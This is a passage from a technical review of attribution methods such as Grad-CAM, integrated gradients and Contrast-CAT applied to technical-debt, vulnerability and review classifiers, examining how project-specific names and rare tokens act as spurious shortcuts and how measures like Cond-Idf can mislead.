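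"Revisit" is specific to one codebase here, but it is also a valid sign of admitted debt. The comment "REVISIT: Remove this code" would admit debt in any project, so a classifier that learns the word from EMF has learned something useful. Other patterns are harder to justify, such as "sss", the fourth-highest single word in the pooled list, which has no obvious meaning.

Two of the researchers judged phrases from a sample of 200 comments. They agreed that 76% were relevant to debt and 8% were irrelevant, and disagreed about the rest. The network had trained on these comments, so neither the ratings nor the list of patterns shows which phrases would help on an unfamiliar project.

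In *An Empirical Study of Gradient-based Explainability Techniques for Self-admitted Technical Debt Detection*, Zhuang, Qu and colleagues (2022) used a similar network to compare saliency maps, which score a word by the gradient at its embedding, with integrated gradients. They did not test Grad-CAM.

They first counted how many of the 62 hand-collected phrases each method recovered. They report 27 for saliency maps and 28 for integrated gradients, with 24 in common, although the saliency counts in their table add up to only 25. Ren and colleagues had found that four of the phrases never occur in this dataset, so neither method could have recovered all 62. A difference of one phrase is too small to rank the methods. The count also measures plausibility, or agreement with human readers, rather than faithfulness.

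Zhuang and colleagues then added up each word's scores over all the comments that admit debt and listed the top 100 words for each method. Some of the totals are:

| Word | Saliency maps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| pad (blank filler) | 2829.1 | not in top 100 |
| todo | 1515.9 | 2136.9 |
| fixme | 191.8 | 289.8 |
| the | 148.2 | not in top 100 |
| hack | 54.9 | 102.8 |
| argouml | 20.0 | not in top 100 |
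| fdietz | 17.6 | 24.9 |
| ugly | not in top 100 | 14.6 |

The padding that brings short comments to a fixed length has the highest total saliency. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between the real input and a blank one. Zhuang and colleagues used padding as the blank, so padding always scores zero with this method. Ordinary Grad-CAM, however, can give padding a nonzero score because a filter with a positive constant is active even on padding.

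Two of the words are names. ArgoUML is one of the ten projects, and "fdietz" is a developer's user name that appears in comments such as "TODO (@author fdietz): show error dialog here". The user name has a higher integrated gradients total than "ugly".

This could be overfitting. By Ren and colleagues' counts, 14.8% of ArgoUML's comments admit debt, compared with 5.1% in the other nine projects combined, so any word that identifies ArgoUML helps to predict the label. Zhuang and colleagues merged the projects and split the comments at random, so the same shortcut would also raise test scores.

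But the totals grow with the number of times a word occurs, so they don't measure how strongly the network responds to a name in any one comment. The example with "fdietz" also contains "TODO", which may be enough by itself for a correct prediction. Counting the projects in which each word occurs would separate the names from the general words, as would a measure such as Cond-Idf, which combines a token's link to a label with its concentration in few projects. Neither would show how predictions change without the names, and Zhuang and colleagues do not report removing or replacing them.

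### Results on unseen projects

Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on nine projects and tested it on the tenth. The average F1 was 0.766, slightly higher than the 0.752 they got by training on 90% of a project's comments and testing on the rest.

That comparison favours the nine-project version, which has much more training data. Apache Ant has only 131 comments that admit debt, so a tenth of them is about 13, and a few unusual comments can change the score a lot. Aiken, Mvula and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Improvement of F1-Scores in Detection of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, reran the same-project test with ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the comments into ten parts and tests on each in turn. The average F1 score rose to 0.801. The table below shows their results beside Ren and colleagues' original scores.

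| Project | Comments admitting debt | Same project, original | Same project, rerun | Trained on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Ant | 131 | 0.445 | 0.66 | 0.660 |
| ArgoUML | 1,413 | 0.932 | 0.92 | 0.878 |
| Columba | 204 | 0.741 | 0.83 | 0.852 |
| EMF | 104 | 0.532 | 0.64 | 0.679 |
| Hibernate | 472 | 0.887 | 0.89 | 0.826 |
| JEdit | 256 | 0.622 | 0.74 | 0.599 |
| JFreeChart | 209 | 0.795 | 0.68 | 0.739 |
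| JMeter | 374 | 0.867 | 0.90 | 0.828 |
| JRuby | 662 | 0.881 | 0.91 | 0.863 |
| SQuirrel | 285 | 0.813 | 0.84 | 0.739 |

Training on other projects lowers the score by an average of 0.035 compared with the rerun, despite the extra data. The last column is less certain than the others because Aiken and colleagues mention that another group could not reproduce the cross-project scores, and they did not check those scores themselves.

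F1 falls most on JEdit, a text editor. The network trained on the other nine projects found only 49% of JEdit's debt comments, though 77% of the comments it flagged did admit debt. Ren and colleagues note that JEdit's developers use words such as "nasty" and "wtf" that are uncommon elsewhere. The network may have missed those comments because the words were new to it, or because it had learned too much from words specific to the other projects and too little from general ones. F1 cannot distinguish between these explanations. Still, an average F1 of 0.766 on unseen projects would be hard to reach if the network relied mostly on project-specific names.

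Results were much worse when networks were trained on a single project, with F1 averaging about 0.56 over the 90 possible pairs of training and test projects. Networks trained on ArgoUML, which has the most debt comments, averaged 0.748 on the other projects, while those trained on JEdit averaged 0.357. When Ren and colleagues continued training each network on 20% of the new project's comments, the overall average rose to 0.79.

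They also ran a user study on 150 comments from three other projects: Guava, RxJava and Commons-lang. Five graduate students labelled each comment and highlighted the words that led to their decision. The network, trained on the original ten projects, reached an F1 of 0.86 against the majority label, and 0.67 when a comment counted as debt only if all five students labelled it as debt.

These scores probably overstate how well the network would perform in ordinary use. To get enough examples of debt, the researchers randomly discarded some of the comments that the network had labelled as free of debt, which also removed some of its misses. By the majority's labels, 29% of the final sample admitted debt, a far higher share than in the original dataset.

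On average, the network and a student both picked 68% of the words that either one picked. Unlike the earlier ratings, this result comes from projects outside the training data, so it suggests that general phrases carried over to new projects. It provides little evidence about private names, which would have meant nothing to the students.

### Four tags, and where they stop working

These classifiers transfer well because developers on unrelated projects use the same tags, such as TODO, FIXME, XXX and HACK, which many programming tools recognise. In *MAT*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019) built a detector that needs no training and only checks whether a comment contains one of these four tags. *How Far Have We Progressed in Identifying Self-admitted Technical Debts?* (2021) reports that this detector matches or beats trained detectors, which wrongly reject many comments that contain a tag.

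Ren and colleagues' network and Zhuang and colleagues' comparison are now mainly of historical interest. Aiken and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer, on 19 projects at a time. With extra sampling of debt comments, it averaged 0.858 on the original ten projects and 0.868 on ten newer ones. They split compound Java names into ordinary words and added a new word to the vocabulary only if it occurred in more than a quarter of the projects, so few project-specific names were likely to enter the vocabulary whole. *Multi-Artifact Analysis of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026) describes a fine-tuned language model that also sorts debt by type, with F1 scores from 0.64 for scientific debt to 0.93 for documentation debt. These scores come from cross-validation, so the training and test sets may share projects.

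Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debts Identification*, trained three detectors, including BERT, on a corrected version of the ten-project dataset and tested how well they transferred to comments in other languages. They also tested the four-tag detector, but not Ren and colleagues' network.

On Python comments, all four scored between 0.954 and 0.965, but a program that always answered "debt" would score about 0.96, because 789 of the 856 comments admit debt. Comments from Dockerfiles, which are scripts for packaging software, are a better test because only 50 of 382 admit debt. On these, BERT scored 0.880 and the four tags alone scored 0.869.

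The same detectors failed on issue reports, proposed code changes and commit messages. The four-tag detector's average F1 fell to 0.027, because people rarely write those tags outside code comments. The trained detectors averaged 0.25 to 0.32, roughly what they would have scored by labelling everything as debt. Seeing "todo" highlighted in a code comment by an attribution method would not have alerted a reader to these failures, since the word is common to all ten projects and is a proper sign of debt in each.

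## Grad-CAM on transformer classifiers

Transformers such as BERT have largely replaced convolutional networks for classifying text and code. Grad-CAM can run on them because every layer has a vector for each token position. But these vectors soon mix in information from other tokens, and many classifiers use only one position from the last layer.

### How attention mixes the tokens

A transformer layer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. To update the hidden state of `buf` in the C function from earlier, the layer uses self-attention. It computes a weight for every token in the function, multiplies a transformed copy of each token's hidden state by its weight, and adds up the results. It then adds this sum to the old hidden state of `buf`, a step known as a skip connection. Leaving out some rescaling and a further transformation of each position, the update is

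$$\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_i + \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,V\mathbf{h}_j$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $V$ is a matrix learned in training. Each layer does this several times in parallel, with separate weights for each "attention head". The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads.

In the small convolutional classifier, an activation depended on two neighbouring words. In a transformer, the hidden state of `buf` depends on the whole function after a single layer. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) points out that each token takes in more context every time the network applies attention. A high score at `buf` in a late layer may therefore be due to `strcpy`, `qv` or anything else in the input.

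The mixing is only partial, because the skip connection carries the old hidden state forward. *AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan et al., 2022) cites a finding that information in BERT passes through skip connections about three times as often as through attention. So a position usually keeps some information about its own token, but a Grad-CAM score doesn't measure how much.

### Positive scores where the gradient is zero

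BERT-type classifiers add a special classification token to the start of every input. The final step reads only that token's hidden state in the last layer and ignores the others. If $h_{p,k}$ is feature $k$ of the hidden state at position $p$ in that layer, then

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_{1,k}} = g_k, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_{p,k}} = 0 \quad\text{for } p \ge 2$$

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all $n$ positions, so the weight of feature $k$ is $g_k/n$. It then applies this weight everywhere:

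$$\text{score}(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k g_k\,h_{p,k}\right)$$

This can be positive at any position. Suppose that there are four positions and two features, with $g = (2, -1)$:

| Position | Hidden state | Own gradient | Grad-CAM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token | (1.5, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.5 |
| `qv` | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 1.25 |
| `strcpy` | (1, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| `buf` | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0.125 |

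The project prefix `qv` gets the highest score, although replacing its hidden state in this layer with zeros would leave the logit unchanged. The score measures how well the hidden state at `qv` matches a pattern that would raise the logit if it occurred at the classification token. The prefix may still have influenced the prediction, since earlier layers can pass information from `qv` to the classification token, but the score doesn't measure that influence.

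Other ways of handling the gradient don't help in this layer. Leaving the classification token out of the average makes every weight zero and the map blank. Multiplying each hidden state by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, gives the classification token a score of 2 and every word a score of 0.

One solution is to use an earlier layer, or the hidden states that enter the last layer, because attention can still carry information from them to the classification token. Another is to use the attention weights. Chefer and colleagues needed a version of Grad-CAM to compare with their own method, and chose the weights that the classification token gives to the other tokens in the last layer. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that Chefer and colleagues presented this as the option that worked best and gave little formal justification.

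Some classifiers instead average the final hidden states of all tokens. This makes Grad-CAM's own averaging harmless, but each hidden state still mixes information from multiple tokens. Classifiers built on GPT-type models usually use only the last token's final hidden state, which gives all earlier positions zero gradient in the final layer.

### Choices that change the ranking

Choosing a layer involves a trade-off, because hidden states near the output are closer to the decision but harder to trace back to individual tokens than those near the input.

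The implementer must also choose whether to apply Grad-CAM to hidden states or attention weights. *Grad-SAM* (2022) uses attention weights to rank the input tokens for BERT's predictions. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, setting negative gradients to zero, and averages the results over all heads and layers. However, a token's contribution depends on its transformed hidden state as well as its attention weight. A semicolon with a weight of 0.6 can contribute less than `strcpy` with a weight of 0.1 if the semicolon's transformed hidden state is close to zero.

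Han, Lee and Lee (*Contrast-CAT*, 2025) compared the two options on BERT classifiers for four sets of reviews. They deleted the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The area under the resulting curve is larger when a method ranks influential tokens first. The area was 0.24 to 0.36 for Grad-SAM and 0.44 to 0.63 for a method that multiplies hidden states by their gradients. Raw attention weights, which use no gradients, scored between the two on all four datasets. Their ranking was also the same for every class, so they can't show which class a token supports.

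Transformer implementations also differ in whether and how they average gradients. The earlier objection to averaging over positions applies here too. Wall and colleagues describe a lung-scan classifier whose developers averaged over features instead, to get one weight per token. Qiang and colleagues don't average; they multiply each token's hidden state by its own gradient.

The ranking of two tokens can reverse depending on whether negative values are removed before or after the attention heads are added. Suppose that two heads contribute 3 and −2.9 to the score of `qv`, and 1 and 0 to the score of `strcpy`. Adding the heads first gives `qv` 0.1 and `strcpy` 1. Removing the negative values first gives `qv` 3 and `strcpy` 1.

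Qiang and colleagues keep negative scores so that users can see which tokens count against a class, but the sign can be misleading. When Han and colleagues applied the gradient-times-hidden-state method to GPT-2 on film reviews, the tokens that mattered most were at the bottom of the ranking. Deleting the highest-scoring tokens first gave an area of only 0.042, compared with 0.703 when the lowest-scoring tokens were deleted first.

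Finally, scores for pieces of a word must become a score for the whole word. For example:

| Name | Scores of its pieces | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `qv_copy_name` | 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| `strcpy` | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The project's own function ranks first by the sum or maximum of its token scores, but the library function ranks first by the mean. Tokenizers tend to split rare names into more pieces, so adding the scores makes codebase-specific names look more important.

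### An audit of 175 papers

Most papers that apply Grad-CAM to image transformers don't explain these choices. Wall and colleagues searched for such papers in April 2026, covering two sources of computer vision and machine learning conference papers and the journal *IEEE Access*. They screened about 550 candidates and read the 175 that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They then sorted the papers by what each cited or explained as the basis for its method:

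| Basis for the method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original Grad-CAM or other methods for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justification, or an earlier transformer version that the paper says it used | 26 | 15% |
| An earlier transformer version, without saying whether the paper used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only a software library | 17 | 10% |
| Nothing | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 described a distinct method and the other 13 adopted one of those methods. Wall and colleagues found that five of the 13 papers describing a distinct method didn't specify exactly which activations it used.

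The missing details matter because Grad-CAM can be calculated in many ways on the same model. Wall and colleagues list six places in each layer from which to take activations or attention weights, and two ways of weighting them, which makes 144 combinations for a standard 12-layer vision transformer. On a photograph of a terrier, some of the maps highlighted the dog and others the background. A researcher could therefore pick the most convincing map, perhaps without meaning to, and readers could not tell.

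The audit covers how clearly papers describe their methods and doesn't test whether the heatmaps are faithful. Some researchers may have used well-defined code that they didn't describe. In 135 of the papers, the heatmaps were only illustrations, so an unclear method may not have affected the main results.

The percentages apply only to image research, and nobody appears to have done a similar count for text or code. The problems with turning patch scores back into a picture and interpreting attention between an image and its caption are also specific to images. Wall and colleagues found that middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer, but people judge plausibility differently for a dog than for a function name. *TextCAM* (2025) reports that token mixing can make Grad-CAM's feature weights less stable in some image transformers, and text models may or may not have the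 same problem.

The zero gradients do carry over to BERT-type text classifiers, because these also read a single position. The choices of layer, activations, weighting and sign still have to be made, since both kinds of network are built from the same sort of layer. "We used Grad-CAM on CodeBERT" (which is a BERT-type model for code) would therefore be as incomplete as the equivalent statement about an image classifier.

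### Decoding a hidden layer back into tokens

In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, Hou and Castanon (2023) try to recover the link between late layers and individual tokens. They multiply each hidden state by its gradient and add up the features, which gives one score per position. They call this Grad-CAM, but it omits the averaging step and is closer to HiResCAM.

They then use a part of the model left over from its original training. BERT-type models first learn to fill in missing words, with a component called the language-model head that converts a hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Hou and Castanon apply this head to the chosen layer and share out each position's score in proportion to the probabilities:

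$$\text{score}(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_p P_p(t)\sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_{p,k}}\,h_{p,k}\right)$$

Here $P_p(t)$ is the probability that the head assigns to token $t$ at position $p$. For instance, if a position has a score of 4 and the head gives "crashes" a probability of 0.5 and "empty" 0.25, the position adds 2 to the score of "crashes" and 1 to that of "empty". The method discards the remaining 1, which belongs to tokens that aren't in the input.

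The decoding uses a head that was trained to decode the last layer of the original model. Hou and Castanon conjecture that the head can also decode earlier layers and that it still works after the model has been retrained as a classifier. Relying on this conjecture could be a particular problem for codebase-specific names, because if the head assigns a rare name a low probability, it may give much of that name's score to common words. The method also produces one score for all occurrences of a token, so it can't show which use of a repeated variable mattered.

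Hou and Castanon tested the method on RoBERTa, a 12-layer model closely related to BERT. One classifier labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset), and another sorted news items into four topics (AG News). In one test, they started with all tokens masked and revealed the highest-scoring ones first. In the other, they masked the highest-scoring tokens first. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, which should be high for revealing and low for masking.

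| Method | SST-2, revealing | SST-2, hiding | AG News, revealing | AG News, hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Gradient times embedding, no decoding | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Decoded, layer 6 | 0.854 | 0.617 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Decoded, layer 7 | 0.867 | 0.609 | not listed | not listed |
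| Decoded, layer 8 | 0.836 | 0.660 | 0.867 | 0.782 |

Decoding a middle layer clearly beat using the embeddings. It also beat integrated gradients on SST-2, but the integrated gradients scores came from a larger version of RoBERTa, so the two aren't directly comparable. On AG News, where the networks were the same size, integrated gradients did about as well at revealing and better at hiding. Hou and Castanon don't report undecoded scores for the middle layers, so the gain over the embeddings may come from the choice of layer, the decoding or both. The best layer also differed between the datasets, and they identified it from the test results.

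They also checked whether the same tokens ranked highly for more than one class. To rank the tokens for each class, they added up each token's scores over all inputs predicted to be in that class, giving extra weight to tokens that are rare in Wikipedia. With a method based on Shapley values, which averages the effect of adding a token in many different orders, the top 50 tokens for world news and the top 50 for sport had 20 in common, including "Reuters", "AP" and fragments of city names. With the decoded scores from layer 6, the two lists had none in common.

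Hou and Castanon treat low overlap as a sign of a good explanation, but it's a poor guide to whether a classifier relies on shortcuts. A project name that the classifier associates only with "vulnerable" would appear in only one list and count as a success. The extra weight for rare words would rank private names higher, even if the classifier hardly used them. And if a news classifier relied on agency names, an explanation that omitted them would look cleaner but hide that reliance.

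### Subtracting a reference

Han and colleagues address a different weakness. Hidden states contain a lot of information that has nothing to do with the class, such as grammar, and multiplying by the gradient may not remove all of it. Their method, Contrast-CAT, builds on AttCAT, which multiplies each hidden state by its gradient and an attention weight and adds up the results over all layers. Contrast-CAT first subtracts the hidden state at the same position in a reference text:

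$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{\ell} \bar a_i^{\,\ell} \sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_{i,k}^{\ell}}\left(h_{i,k}^{\ell} - r_{i,k}^{\ell}\right)$$

In this formula, $\ell$ is the layer, $\bar a_i^{\,\ell}$ is token $i$'s average attention weight in that layer, and $r$ is the reference's hidden state. The references are training texts for which the classifier gives the class being explained a probability below 0.001. For example, to explain why "It is very slow" was classified as negative, Han and colleagues used sentences such as "It is a whole lot of fun". Contrast-CAT gave "slow" the highest score, while AttCAT missed it.

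The method makes a separate map for each of 30 references. It tests each map by deleting the top-scoring tokens one at a time, then averages only the maps for which these deletions cause an unusually large drop in the predicted probability.

Han and colleagues tested five models, from BERT to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, on Amazon, Yelp and two sets of film reviews, and on AG News. With BERT, the areas for deleting the highest-scoring tokens first were:

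| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-SAM | 0.312 | 0.235 | 0.356 | 0.266 |
| Gradient times hidden state | 0.482 | 0.440 | 0.452 | 0.632 |
| AttCAT | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
| TIS, which masks groups of tokens | 0.560 | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.618 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |

Contrast-CAT also had the largest area on AG News, at 0.434 compared with 0.354 for TIS. But most of its lead comes from the selection step, which chooses maps by deleting tokens, the same method the experiment uses to score them. Without that step, its average over the four review datasets falls from 0.696 to 0.556, slightly above the 0.534 for TIS. Deletion can also mislead because a text with missing words may be unlike anything the classifier saw in training.

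The choice of reference has a large effect. When Han and colleagues used references from the same class as the input, the area on Amazon reviews fell from 0.703 to 0.144.

They didn't test classifiers of source code, where the reference's project could matter as much as its class. Suppose one feature at `qv` has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 2. If the reference comes from another project and has an activation of 0.5 there, the feature contributes (3 − 0.5) × 2 = 5 to the score, before the attention weight is applied. If the reference is another `qv` function with the same prefix at the same position, its activation might be 2.8, and the feature would contribute only 0.4.

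A classifier that treats `qv` as a sign of vulnerability would rarely give a `qv` function a probability of "vulnerable" below 0.001, so nearly all the references would come from other projects. The `qv` prefix would then keep most of its score, as would anything else that distinguishes the project's code from the references, including real differences in how the code handles memory.

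## Project-specific names in CodeBERT-type models

Li and colleagues' study of CodeBERT provides the most direct evidence on whether code classifiers depend on project-specific names. They scored input tokens with integrated gradients rather than Grad-CAM, and proposed a measure called Cond-Idf to explain why some tokens score highly. The percentages in this section come from the first version of their paper, dated January 2022. The version published in May 2024 has a new abstract, which refers more broadly to code models based on large language models. Li and colleagues say there that these models do worse on unseen projects when they rely heavily on project-specific shortcuts.

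### Which tokens scored highest

The study covers vulnerability detection and type inference. In type inference, the classifier predicts whether a variable holds a number, text or something else when the code doesn't state it.

Integrated gradients moves each embedding in a straight line from its blank value to its real one, and gives token $i$ the score

$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_k (x_{i,k}-b_{i,k})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{i,k}}\big(\mathbf{b}+t(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big)\,dt$$

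where $x_{i,k}$ is number $k$ in the token's embedding, $b_{i,k}$ is the same number in the blank input, and $t$ is the fraction of the distance covered. The scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the logit for the real input and the logit for the blank one.

Dividing this total among tokens can be misleading when the tokens interact. Suppose a logit rises by 3 if both `qv` and `strcpy` are present and doesn't change if only one is. If $q$ and $c$ represent their presence, from 0 to 1, the increase is $3qc$. The gradient for `qv` is 1.5 halfway along the path, and its average over the whole path is also 1.5. Each token therefore scores 1.5, although `qv` alone would add nothing and removing it when both are present would lower the logit by 3.

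Li and colleagues then checked whether the highest-scoring tokens were self-defined names, meaning variable and function names that developers made up. For type inference, they counted a sample if its top tokens included at least one self-defined name, but for vulnerability detection, they counted a sample only if all its top tokens were self-defined names. As more top tokens are considered, the share of samples counted must rise or stay level for type inference and fall or stay level for vulnerability detection, so the opposite trends in their results don't reflect a difference in how the classifiers behave.

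The shares are also hard to interpret without knowing how common self-defined names are. As a rough comparison, the C function `qv_copy_name` has 30 tokens if each name, number and punctuation mark counts as one. Six of them are self-defined names: `qv_copy_name` once, `src` twice and `buf` three times. The table compares Li and colleagues' results with what a random ranking of those 30 tokens would give.

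| Top tokens considered | Type inference, at least one self-defined name | Random ranking, same rule | Vulnerability detection, only self-defined names | Random ranking, same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8% | 20% | 69.1% | 20% |
| 2 | 61.7% | 37% | 58.6% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 50% | 48.1% | 0.5% |

Only the first row allows a direct comparison between the tasks, because the two rules are identical when only the top token is considered. A self-defined name ranked first in 69.1% of the vulnerability samples but only 12.8% of the type inference samples. The vulnerability result is far above what chance would produce in the example function. The type inference result of 74.8% is weaker evidence than it appears, because a random ranking would often put at least one such name in the top three. However, one short function represents a dataset poorly, and the share of self-defined names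 will vary with the programming language and the tokenizer.

Self-defined names are also a much larger group than codebase-specific ones. `buf` and `src` are self-defined, but thousands of projects use them. Such names are often good evidence in type inference, since a variable called `path` usually holds text and one called `count` usually holds a number, whoever wrote the code. The 74.8% therefore includes names that would help on an unfamiliar project. Ranking names first is harder to justify in a vulnerability detector, because renaming a variable throughout a function can't make the function safe. A name such as `unchecked_len` could still hint at what the developer did, though.

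A different attribution method might have ranked the tokens differently. *How Faithful Are Post hoc Explanations for Transformer Based Software Models* (2026) reports that existing methods often give unstable or inconsistent scores on code, and lists CodeBERT among the widely used models. Integrated gradients has an advantage over Grad-CAM here because it calculates scores at the embeddings, before attention has mixed the tokens, so each score belongs to a particular token. If CodeBERT relies on project-specific names, a Grad-CAM map from a late layer could miss this or place the score on another token.

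### Cond-Idf

Li and colleagues' measure combines how often a token goes with a label and how few projects contain it:

$$\text{Cond-Idf}(t,y)=P(y\mid t)\times\log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

Here $P(y\mid t)$ is the share of samples containing token $t$ that have label $y$, $N$ is the number of projects, and $n_t$ is the number of projects that contain the token. The second factor adapts inverse document frequency, which search engines use to give rare words more weight. Li and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm. The examples below use natural logarithms, and another base would multiply every value by the same constant.

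In a dataset of 100 projects, suppose that `qv` occurs in one project and 90% of the functions containing it are vulnerable. Suppose that `strcpy` occurs in 80 projects and 70% of its functions are vulnerable. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\texttt{qv}:\quad & 0.9\times\log(100/1)\approx 0.9\times 4.61\approx 4.14\\
\texttt{strcpy}:\quad & 0.7\times\log(100/80)\approx 0.7\times 0.22\approx 0.16
\end{aligned}
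$$

The private prefix has about 27 times the Cond-Idf of the library function, mostly because it occurs in fewer projects. Even if every function that called `strcpy` were vulnerable, the Cond-Idf of `strcpy` would be only 0.22. A name found in one project would exceed that if 5% of the functions containing it were vulnerable. A token that occurs in all 100 projects always has a Cond-Idf of zero.

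The formula also ignores how common the label is. If half of all functions are vulnerable, a private name whose functions are vulnerable half the time doesn't help predict the label, yet its Cond-Idf is 2.30. The problem is worse for a more common label. If 95% of functions are safe, an uninformative name from a single project has a Cond-Idf of about 4.4 for "safe". Replacing $P(y\mid t)$ with the logarithm of $P(y\mid t)/P(y)$ would fix this, because that logarithm is zero for an uninformative token.

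If Cond-Idf were calculated on the pieces of names that CodeBERT receives, it would be close to zero for common pieces such as `copy` and `name`, even though `qv_copy_name` is unique and the model can recognise the combination. The number of projects also matters. With only two, the second factor can only be 0 or 0.69, so a widely used library function that happens to be missing from one project looks as project-specific as a private name.

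Cond-Idf will also miss shortcuts that many projects share. In the dataset Arp and colleagues criticised, for example, code with a buffer size of 32 was nearly always safe. If the number 32 occurred in 90 of 100 projects, its Cond-Idf for "safe" would be only about 0.10.

### Why rare names match labels by chance

A name that occurs in only one training function matches that function's label perfectly. If half of all functions are vulnerable, a name that occurs in three functions has a one in eight chance that all three are vulnerable. Large codebases contain tens of thousands of rare names, so many of them will occur mostly with one label by chance.

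Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, estimate how many. Their model has $D$ training examples in two equally likely classes and $V$ uninformative tokens, each of which is equally common in both classes. They call a token spurious if its frequencies in the training data nevertheless differ by more than a chosen amount:

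$$\log\frac{\hat p_1}{\hat p_0}>\gamma$$

where $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ are the token's observed frequencies in the two classes. For tokens whose true frequency is at most $p$, they derive an expected number of spurious tokens of at least

$$V\left(1-\Phi\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right),\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The formula relies on the log ratio being roughly normal, with a spread $\sigma$ that grows as the token gets rarer.

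The printed value of $\sigma^2$ is too small. Each class contains only $D/2$ examples, and both frequencies vary, so the variance formula in the proof gives

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{D/2}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)+\frac{1}{D/2}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)=\frac{4}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

The lower bound remains valid under the normal approximation, but it can be far below the actual number of spurious names. Suppose there are 10,000 functions, half of them vulnerable, and 20,000 uninformative names that each have a 0.1% chance of occurring in any function, so that a name occurs in ten functions on average. If a name counts as spurious when it is more than twice as frequent in vulnerable functions as in safe ones, then $\gamma=\log 2\approx 0.69$. The printed formula gives about 280 spurious names, and using the larger variance gives about 2,730. Calculating the probability directly, without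 the normal approximation, gives roughly 2,600.

The number falls quickly as names become more common:

| Average number of functions containing each name | $\sigma$, with the larger variance | Expected spurious names out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 2,730 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 280 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | practically none |

These figures count only names that seem to indicate "vulnerable". By symmetry, about as many would seem to indicate "safe". Sorting tokens by how well they predict a label will therefore place rare names near the top, even when none of them has a real connection to the label.

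Some lopsided names are not accidents of this kind. In the invented example of the `qv_` prefix, 36 of 40 functions were vulnerable. If 20,000 uninformative names each occurred in 40 functions, the expected number at least that lopsided would be about 0.002, so chance is a poor explanation for `qv_`. Its 40 functions came from one team during a careless year, so their labels are related, whereas Kuleshov and colleagues assume that examples are independent.

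The distinction affects what a developer should do. Adding functions from any source would weaken a chance correlation, because the mix of labels on functions containing the name would move towards the average. Adding functions from the careless team would only strengthen the association with `qv_`. The developer would need safe `qv_` functions or a test on other projects to break that association. Copied code causes a related problem. If ten functions containing a name are near-copies of each other, they will probably share a label and provide little more evidence about the name than a single example.

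A dataset can contain spurious names that a classifier doesn't use. Kuleshov and colleagues also assume that inserting a spurious token raises the score of the associated class. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word, this is true by construction because the log ratio is the weight. It isn't guaranteed for neural networks, which may not learn to use a name that helps on only three examples, particularly if training stops early or better evidence is available.

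Kuleshov and colleagues support the assumption for neural networks with experiments on altered text. In one, they searched for word replacements that would mislead a classifier of Yelp reviews while keeping the meaning similar. Replacing about 10% of words on average cut a recurrent network's accuracy from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random changes left it at 94.5%. This shows that the network responds strongly to some replacements, but the search chose them for their effect on the network, not because the words appeared mostly with one label in the training data.

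The same altered reviews reduced a convolutional network's accuracy only from 94.2% to 85.2%. Both networks trained on the same dataset, so both could have learned the same chance correlations. If those correlations explained most of the first network's errors, the convolutional network's accuracy should probably have fallen further.

### Rare calls that really are dangerous

Some rare tokens should get a high score. The C library function `gets` reads a line of input into a buffer without limiting the line's length, so a long enough line will overwrite the memory after the buffer. The function was removed from the C standard in 2011, and few current projects call it. Suppose it occurs in only one of the 100 training projects, in three functions that are all vulnerable. Its Cond-Idf would then be 4.61, higher than the 4.14 for `qv`.

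A classifier that learned about `gets` from this one project would have learned something that holds in every project. But a developer who saw `gets` highlighted, found it in only one project, and interpreted the attribution score in the usual way would conclude that the classifier had overfit. Cond-Idf would seem to confirm that conclusion.

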